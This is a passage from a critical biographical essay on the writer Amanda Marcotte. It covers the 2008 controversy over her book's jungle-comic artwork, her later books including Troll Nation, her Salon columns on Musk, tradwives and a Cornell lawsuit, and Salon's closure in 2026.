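The op-ed is Marcotte's strongest evidence because anyone can check it, and it does discuss pregnancy without acknowledging the pregnant woman. Kennedy's sentence was about a mother's love for her child, and Marcotte went well beyond it when she said it reduced a woman to her uterus. She also accused Quiverfull families of hypocrisy for calling the pill unnatural while relying on modern medicine to survive ten or eighteen births. That criticism applies to people who object to contraception because it is technology, but not to those who object because it prevents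 births.

Marcotte told Filipovic that one of the hardest things about the book was keeping her own voice, which she needed in order to be funny, while being as inclusive as the left expected.

### The jungle pictures

Seal Press had decorated the chapter openings with panels from *Lorna, the Jungle Girl*, a 1950s Marvel comic. The panels showed a blonde white woman rescuing a white man by fighting off wild animals and dark-skinned men carrying spears.

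Readers had already objected to the book's imagery in August 2007, when Marcotte posted the planned cover on Pandagon. It showed a gorilla carrying off a scantily dressed woman, which readers said recalled *King Kong* and old racist images of black men. She passed the complaint on and the publisher dropped the cover, but she did not fully accept the criticism. She wrote that people could safely take retro imagery from "avowed liberals" as "at least an attempt at coy irony".

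The pictures inside the book drew little notice until late April. In *The Jungle Book*, published in The Root in June 2008, Kate Tuttle wrote that black bloggers were rallying against them by the end of March, but Dean's dated record shows that the earlier anger had another cause. The blogger Blackamazon had cursed Seal Press after WAM!, and its two editors had replied in her comments that they wanted more women of color and that she was "hating". On April 22, Jill Filipovic, who had interviewed Marcotte for AlterNet, advertised one of Marcotte's readings on Feministe. A commenter who had read the book then described the pictures, and Filipovic admitted that she had "glossed over" them.

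Holly posted scans on April 24. In Feministe's *You know, the jungle*, she explained that the book's title made the jungle stand for everything hostile to feminists, so the drawings put dark-skinned people where the text had right-wing pundits and religious hypocrites. They also showed a woman gaining power by helping a white man against "savage" natives, a bargain Holly thought women had too often been offered in real life. A 2014 blog review with the same title as the book, *It's a Jungle Out There*, called it troubling to use a jungle, typically a tropical place, as a symbol for sexism.

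Schwyzer at first defended the pictures as partly ironic, then changed his mind. The defense fails because the joke only reversed the roles of the man and the woman who rescued him, while the natives were the same as in the 1950s. The pictures also clashed embarrassingly with the text. In the Quiverfull chapter, Marcotte ridiculed conservatives for fearing "brown hordes", a few pages from a picture of her heroine fighting one. In a review quoted by Adweek, a customer called it "laughable" that she had tried to discuss racism in such a book.

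Seal Press and Marcotte apologized on April 25. Hoyden About Town's *Seal Press and Amanda Marcotte respond to racist artwork in Jungle quagmire* (2008) reprinted both statements. The editors said they had wanted "a campy, retro package" and "were not thinking". They promised to remove the pictures from the reprint already under way and to look for anti-racist training. They also wrote that the comic did not reflect their views on beauty, the right to bear arms or foreign policy, which many readers thought made light of the complaint. They later added that the images were racist and "not okay under any circumstances".

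Marcotte's statement was shorter and better. She wrote that she had not picked the pictures but should have noticed the problem earlier, and that there was "no excuse". She said that she respected anyone who boycotted the book, and that she would tear the pages out of her own copy and keep them as a reminder. The apology was plainer than her conditional one during the Edwards campaign. The editors confirmed that she had not chosen the art, but she had seen readers object to the same kind of picture eight months earlier, so she was right to accept some of the blame.

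Some critics wanted more than that. Commenters at Hoyden About Town pointed out that nobody had apologized to Blackamazon, who had by then closed her blog for a time. One of them, Fire Fly, was angry that white bloggers were thanking Marcotte and the editors, as though an apology for racism were theirs to accept.

The two disputes came up again years later. In February 2013, Marcotte posted a tweet crediting several of her friends with creating online feminism. Conley (2013) replied in *An Open Letter to Amanda Marcotte*, which brought up both the immigration article and the jungle pictures but noted that Marcotte had denied taking anyone's ideas. Conley's own account of early online feminism included brownfemipower and the women who had organized relief online after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

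### *Get Opinionated* and the secular circuit

Seal Press still published Marcotte's second book after the quarrel. *Get Opinionated: A Progressive's Guide to Finding Your Voice (and Taking a Little Action)* came out on March 16, 2010. At 256 pages, it was longer than her first book and covered much more than sexism. The publisher's description, from Hachette Book Group, lists the environment, reproductive rights, taxes, gay and transgender rights, health care, the wars on terror and drugs, and the culture wars. According to the description, the book will help readers work out which issues they care about, or which make them angriest, and why.

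Marcotte had written her first book under George W. Bush, as a guide to surviving among opponents. By 2010 Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress, and Feministing described the new book as a blueprint for progressives while they were in the majority, at least for now. It was still a handbook, and the "little action" in its subtitle returned to her earlier advice that women should put politics ahead of perfecting their own lives.

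Marcotte also spoke to atheists and to skeptics, people who organize to debunk pseudoscience and supernatural claims. She appeared at Skepticon, SkepchickCon and the second Women in Secularism conference, and in 2013 the Secular Student Alliance listed her among its speakers.

In her Quiverfull chapter, Marcotte had already made an argument about religion and feminism that suited such audiences. She wrote that the movement's followers tended to confuse "God" with "husband". She quoted their list of frequently asked questions, where they told a wife worn out by pregnancy that her body was the Lord's and that she was under her husband's authority. By this argument, religion protects a husband's wishes from challenge, since a wife who refuses him is also disobeying God. The quotation supports the argument for Quiverfull, but it is much weaker evidence about believers who don't think that husbands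 should rule their wives.

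## What did she do at Salon, and what does Troll Nation argue?

Marcotte worked at Salon for eleven years, from the end of Pandagon in September 2015 until the magazine closed. Her title was senior politics writer, and she mostly wrote commentary. She took a news story, an academic study or a quarrel on social media and explained what she thought it revealed about the right. She sometimes interviewed experts, but otherwise her method and tone were similar to those of her blog.

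Salon also gave her a newsletter and a weekly YouTube show, both called *Standing Room Only*. She hosted, wrote and helped produce the show. Salon described the newsletter as biweekly, meaning twice a week. Marcotte published twelve issues between March 6 and April 14, 2026, on Tuesdays and Fridays. The Tuesday issues were longer and mostly about Donald Trump, including his war with Iran. Five of the six Friday issues were about how men and women behaved in Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement. One discussed the "failed masculinity" of his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and another discussed the movement's fondness for gym selfies.

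One Salon biography lists her 2024 press award as first place in the Los Angeles Press Club awards, and another lists it as first place in the National Arts and Entertainment Journalism awards. These are almost certainly the same prize, because the press club runs the national awards. Neither biography gives the category or the winning article.

### The argument of *Troll Nation*

Marcotte's third book, *Troll Nation*, came out on April 24, 2018, fifteen months after Trump took office. Unlike her first two books, which were handbooks, it tried to explain how he had won. An internet troll provokes people for the pleasure of upsetting them, and Marcotte thought the word now fit the American right as a whole. She introduced the book in a Salon video with a story about some of her favorite online trolls.

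According to the publisher's description on OverDrive, Marcotte argued that the right had spent decades before Trump turning from reasoned argument to "a rhetoric of pure resentment". She gave right-wing media, above all Fox News, a large part in this. According to the description on Goodreads, conservatives resented journalists, activists, feminists, city dwellers and college professors, whom they blamed for stealing "their" country.

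Marcotte then argued that conservative politicians and pundits had given up hope of winning arguments and turned instead to conspiracy theories, bad-faith claims and the culture war, the political conflict over religion, sex, race and national identity. After decades of this, their voters were ready for "a mindless bully like Donald Trump". She saw him as the "inevitable result" of what the Republican Party had become, not as someone who had hijacked it. If Republicans mainly wanted to see liberals humiliated, his rudeness was part of his appeal, which would explain why his insults lost him so little of their support.

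The bookseller Hugendubel reproduces the book's jacket praise from two journalists on the left. David Corn of Mother Jones called it "a disturbing but valuable guide" and agreed that Trumpism continued a long effort to exploit racial and cultural resentments. Joan Walsh, who had been Salon's editor during the Edwards affair, liked its reminder that "the angry mob is just a very noisy minority". Publishers usually seek such endorsements from people likely to be friendly, so they show what allies valued in the book but not whether it convinced anyone else.

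Conservatives objected when she made the same kind of argument in her columns. In December 2019 she wrote about what conservatives mean when they say "Merry Christmas". Hays (2019) replied in *Salon's Marcotte*, published on NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticizes the press. He accused her of hating Christmas and of calling people who celebrate it hypocrites whose greeting really means "fuck you". He answered that most people of either party like Christmas enough to just have a good time. Hays overstated her claim, which his own headline limits to conservatives. But he had found a real problem with explaining politics by spite, because people often have an ordinary reason for doing what annoys their opponents.

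The problem is worse for policy. To show that spite drives the right, Marcotte needed cases in which conservatives had to choose between annoying liberals and getting what they wanted. Usually the same choice does both. Someone who voted for Trump to get an abortion ban cast the same vote as someone who wanted to upset feminists. In 2022 three justices he had appointed helped overturn *Roe v. Wade*, giving abortion opponents what they had sought for almost fifty years. In her chapter on Quiverfull, Marcotte herself had treated religious conservatives as people with a program.

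"Inevitable" is also too strong. A resentful base may explain why Trump won the Republican nomination, but he lost the popular vote in 2016 and became president through narrow wins in a few states. If Walsh was right that angry voters were a minority, Trump also needed people who voted for him for other reasons.

### Elon Musk as a troll

Her thesis works better for conduct that involves little or no policy, and the billionaire Elon Musk gave her examples in early 2025. At an event celebrating Trump's inauguration that January, he twice made a stiff-armed gesture that many viewers took for a Nazi salute. Marcotte's Salon column about it, *Elon Musk’s salute falls flat* (2025), appeared two days later.

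Marcotte compared Musk's gesture to the "OK" hand sign, which white nationalists had taken up about ten years earlier. She wrote that they flashed it in an exaggerated way to signal to one another and to bait liberals into calling it racist. Moderates and journalists would then scold the liberals for being paranoid. She said this stopped only after the man who attacked a mosque in New Zealand made the sign in court. She argued that Musk was using the same tactic when he responded to the outcry by tweeting that comparing everyone to Hitler was "tired".

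Marcotte advised progressives not to debate what Musk had meant by the gesture. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called it "an awkward gesture in a moment of enthusiasm", and she admitted that nobody could be certain of his intentions. She pointed instead to the neo-Nazis who were delighted by it, his failure to disown them, and his support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. This is more careful than her book, because anyone can check those things without knowing what Musk intended. But she also wrote that progressives often had a "misplaced faith" in "the power of reason and evidence", which is an odd complaint since her own book blames conservatives for abandoning reasoned argument. Her defense was that undecided people listen better when nobody is haranguing them.

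A month later Musk was leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was firing federal workers in large numbers. In *What Elon Musk's war on federal workers owes to Gamergate*, Marcotte (2025) traced DOGE's methods to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign from a decade earlier. Gamergate began when a video game developer's former boyfriend turned a mob against her, and it spread to other feminists who worked on games or criticized them.

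Marcotte thought DOGE had copied three things from Gamergate. The first was a respectable pretext. Gamergate's supporters said they cared about "ethics in journalism", and Musk said he was saving money. She complained that newspapers kept repeating his phrase in headlines even when the articles showed that his figures were wrong. The second was a scapegoat, with federal workers replacing young feminists as the people frustrated men could blame for their disappointments. The third was treating cruelty as a game. Musk liked to call opponents "NPCs", gamers' shorthand for characters no player controls, and that February he waved a chainsaw on stage at a conservative conference.

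The resemblance in style is convincing, but her claim that DOGE drew largely on the same men is not, since she took it mainly from the journalist Max Read and offered no names or numbers. She was also inconsistent about whether Gamergate mattered. Near the start she called it an early sign of "a full-blown fascist movement", and near the end she wrote that its supporters had "accomplished nothing".

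Marcotte also did not settle on a motive for Musk. Her column portrays him as enjoying other people's pain, but it also accuses him of crippling agencies that could investigate his companies. If that was his purpose, the trolling was a distraction from an ordinary conflict of interest. She wrote about him again on March 20, mocking his complaints of persecution and finding him unconvincing as the martyr in the title of AlterNet's *'MAGA martyr'*.

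### Tradwives and their husbands

Marcotte wrote more often about relations between men and women on the right. She regularly covered the "tradwife", or traditional wife, a woman who posts videos about the happiness of keeping house and submitting to her husband. In a 2023 Salon column, she described this as largely a social media trend of attractive white women, most of whom were more like ambitious businesswomen than any outspoken feminist. She also discussed the trend on the public television program *To the Contrary*, in PBS SoCal's *"Tradwives" vs. Reality*.

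By 2024 she was treating the ideal of the submissive wife as a danger. In an Election Day column about wives who hid their votes for Kamala Harris, Marcotte (2024) warned that men were hearing that it was normal "to bully and abuse their wives". She said this was also being used to justify policies that would make it harder for women to leave. Here she attributed a policy goal to the right rather than spite.

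Her fullest statement on the subject is *Why MAGA men actually loathe tradwives*, published in Salon on April 8, 2026. Tradwife videos promise women that if they submit to their husbands, their husbands will cherish and protect them. Marcotte called this a lie, citing a study in *Psychology of Women Quarterly* that surveyed nearly 600 men aged 18 to 29. Those who liked the tradwife movement were openly hostile and described submissive wives as lazy and parasitic. The researchers had expected them to think of women as fragile and precious.

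The sociologist Jessica Calarco told Marcotte that "if you hate your wife," it is easier to justify living off her unpaid work. Marcotte added that a man who believes women exist to serve him will find it humiliating to thank his wife, and will resent her for needing anything. As an example, she cited Lauren Southern, a former right-wing media figure who wrote in a memoir that her husband treated her with growing contempt as she tried harder to please him. She also cited Louis Theroux's documentary about anti-feminist podcasters, some of whom boasted of sleeping around while their girlfriends stayed home.

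The survey is good evidence against the idea that men who praise submissive wives must respect them. It measured young men's attitudes, so it does not show how husbands treat their wives. Marcotte did not say how many of the men were married or supported Trump, yet the headline was about "MAGA men". AlterNet's *MAGA men secretly despise conservative women they claim to cherish* went further, extending the men's contempt from tradwives to conservative women.

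Southern e-mailed Salon to deny the column's claim that she was a white nationalist, and the magazine added her denial along with its reasons for using the label. Hannah Neeleman, who runs the Ballerina Farm account with her husband, had already rejected claims that their marriage was unhappy. Marcotte nevertheless saw signs of contempt in a newspaper profile of the couple, such as the apron he gave her when she had asked for a trip to Greece. Marcotte conceded that outsiders can't really know a marriage, but called the concession "throat-clearing". Neeleman is also a poor example of a trapped wife because, with more than 10 million followers and a company, she resembles the businesswomen of the 2023 column more than the isolated, penniless women Calarco had in mind.

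### Does she generalize from a few cases?

Conservative critics made this their main complaint in the fall of 2026. On September 28 Marcotte wrote about "wife schools", where Christian influencers teach women how to be better wives, and argued that they could not fix "MAGA husbands". Marks (2026) responded the same day with *Salon’s Amanda Marcotte’s Obsession With MAGA Needs An Intervention* on Victory Girls, a conservative blog written by women.

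Marks admitted that some of the influencers gave ridiculous advice. One, whom Marcotte called a "self-proclaimed marriage expert", was 21. But Marks objected to the way "Christian becomes conservative, conservative becomes tradwife, tradwife becomes MAGA". When a husband forgets the trash or never books his own dentist appointments, she wrote, that's "two people sharing a house", not a political phenomenon.

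A few days earlier, another writer at the blog had made a similar complaint. Carr (2026) ridiculed Marcotte in *Salon: Clavicular Is The Picture Of MAGA Manhood* for presenting a single influencer, known as Clavicular, as the image and "real danger" of MAGA manhood.

Marcotte's method has some merit, because influencers with large audiences shape what people think is normal, and what they sell gives some idea of what their followers want. But a large audience does not prove that followers agree with the influencer. Marks joked that the left spends more time watching tradwives than conservative women do, and Marcotte's own long interest in them suggests that this is partly true. The forgotten dentist appointments do not show that conservative marriages are unusually unhappy, because liberal husbands forget them too. To show that, she needed to compare conservative marriages with other marriages.

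This charge fits some columns better than others. The column on tradwives at least had a survey behind it, and its anecdotes came second. When she wrote about Musk, she was describing one powerful man, whose behavior mattered whether or not it was typical.

### The Cornell column

On October 2, 2026, Marcotte discussed a civil lawsuit in which a former Cornell University student alleged that several members of a fraternity had raped her in 2024. The case had become national news that September after the campus newspaper published an editorial about it. *Nine Years After #MeToo, One Answer for Survivors Is ‘So What?’* (Greene, 2026) described efforts to expose the anonymous plaintiff's identity.

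In Salon's *Cornell assault case shows #MeToo didn’t go far enough* (2026), Marcotte called the backlash against the plaintiff "a witch hunt". #MeToo, a movement in which women spoke publicly about sexual harassment and assault, became widespread in 2017. Marcotte wrote that it was meant to make speaking out safe, but that accusers still often suffered more than the people they accused. The plaintiff had left the university, while most of the accused men had not. Marcotte blamed right-wing media for profiting from men's anger at women's growing equality, and told conservatives who believed in due process to let the case run its course.

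Carr (2026), in *Marcotte Thinks #MeToo Has Not Gone Far Enough*, quoted much of the column to attack it. She called the accused men disgusting but doubted that a crime had occurred, citing text messages sent after the party. She also thought #MeToo had discredited itself because Hollywood stars had kept quiet about the film producer Harvey Weinstein until it suited them to speak. Neither point addresses Marcotte's complaint about the treatment of accusers. Carr then called the plaintiff "insecure" and blamed her "bad decisions", the kind of comment on an accuser's character that Marcotte had asked people not to make.

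Other critics recalled the Duke lacrosse case, in which Marcotte had declared guilty three men who turned out to be innocent. She was more careful this time. She wrote of "alleged" victims, acknowledged that such cases are often complex, and said it was possible that "there is not a crime here".

But the comparison weakens one of her arguments. She dismissed the claim that women have immense power to ruin men with false accusations as "paranoid and unsupported". The Duke case was a counterexample, and she had taken part in it herself. One case cannot show that this happens often, and Marcotte was right to object to people who talk as if it did. Likewise, one lawsuit could not establish her own claim about what happens to accusers "much — if not most — of the time". She had better support for saying that institutions find it easier to suppress accusations. According to Greene, The New York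 Times reported that campus police omitted the plaintiff's clear statement that she had been raped from their account to prosecutors.

### The end of Salon

Marcotte was still writing about masculinity in the weeks before the November midterm elections. In an October column, she wrote that conservatives were obsessed with the "bro" energy of Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat. Carr (2026) mocked the column in *Marcotte Stumps Hard For El-Sayed*.

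On November 5, 2026, two days after the elections, Salon announced that it was ceasing publication. In its farewell letter, Salon (2026) called itself "an idea about what journalism could be" and recalled the small group of journalists who started it when the web was new. *Salon, Pioneering Digital News Website, Shutters After 31 Years* (Lindsay, 2026) gives the launch date as November 20, 1995, so the site closed about two weeks before its 31st anniversary. Its last editor-in-chief was Joseph Neese, who had been at Salon since 2017.

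Salon cited financial reasons for closing, according to Carr (2026) in *Salon Says Sayonara, Get Your Daily TDS Somewhere Else*. "TDS" stands for "Trump derangement syndrome", a conservative taunt for people who dislike Trump. Victory Girls illustrated its post on the closure with a picture of Marcotte.
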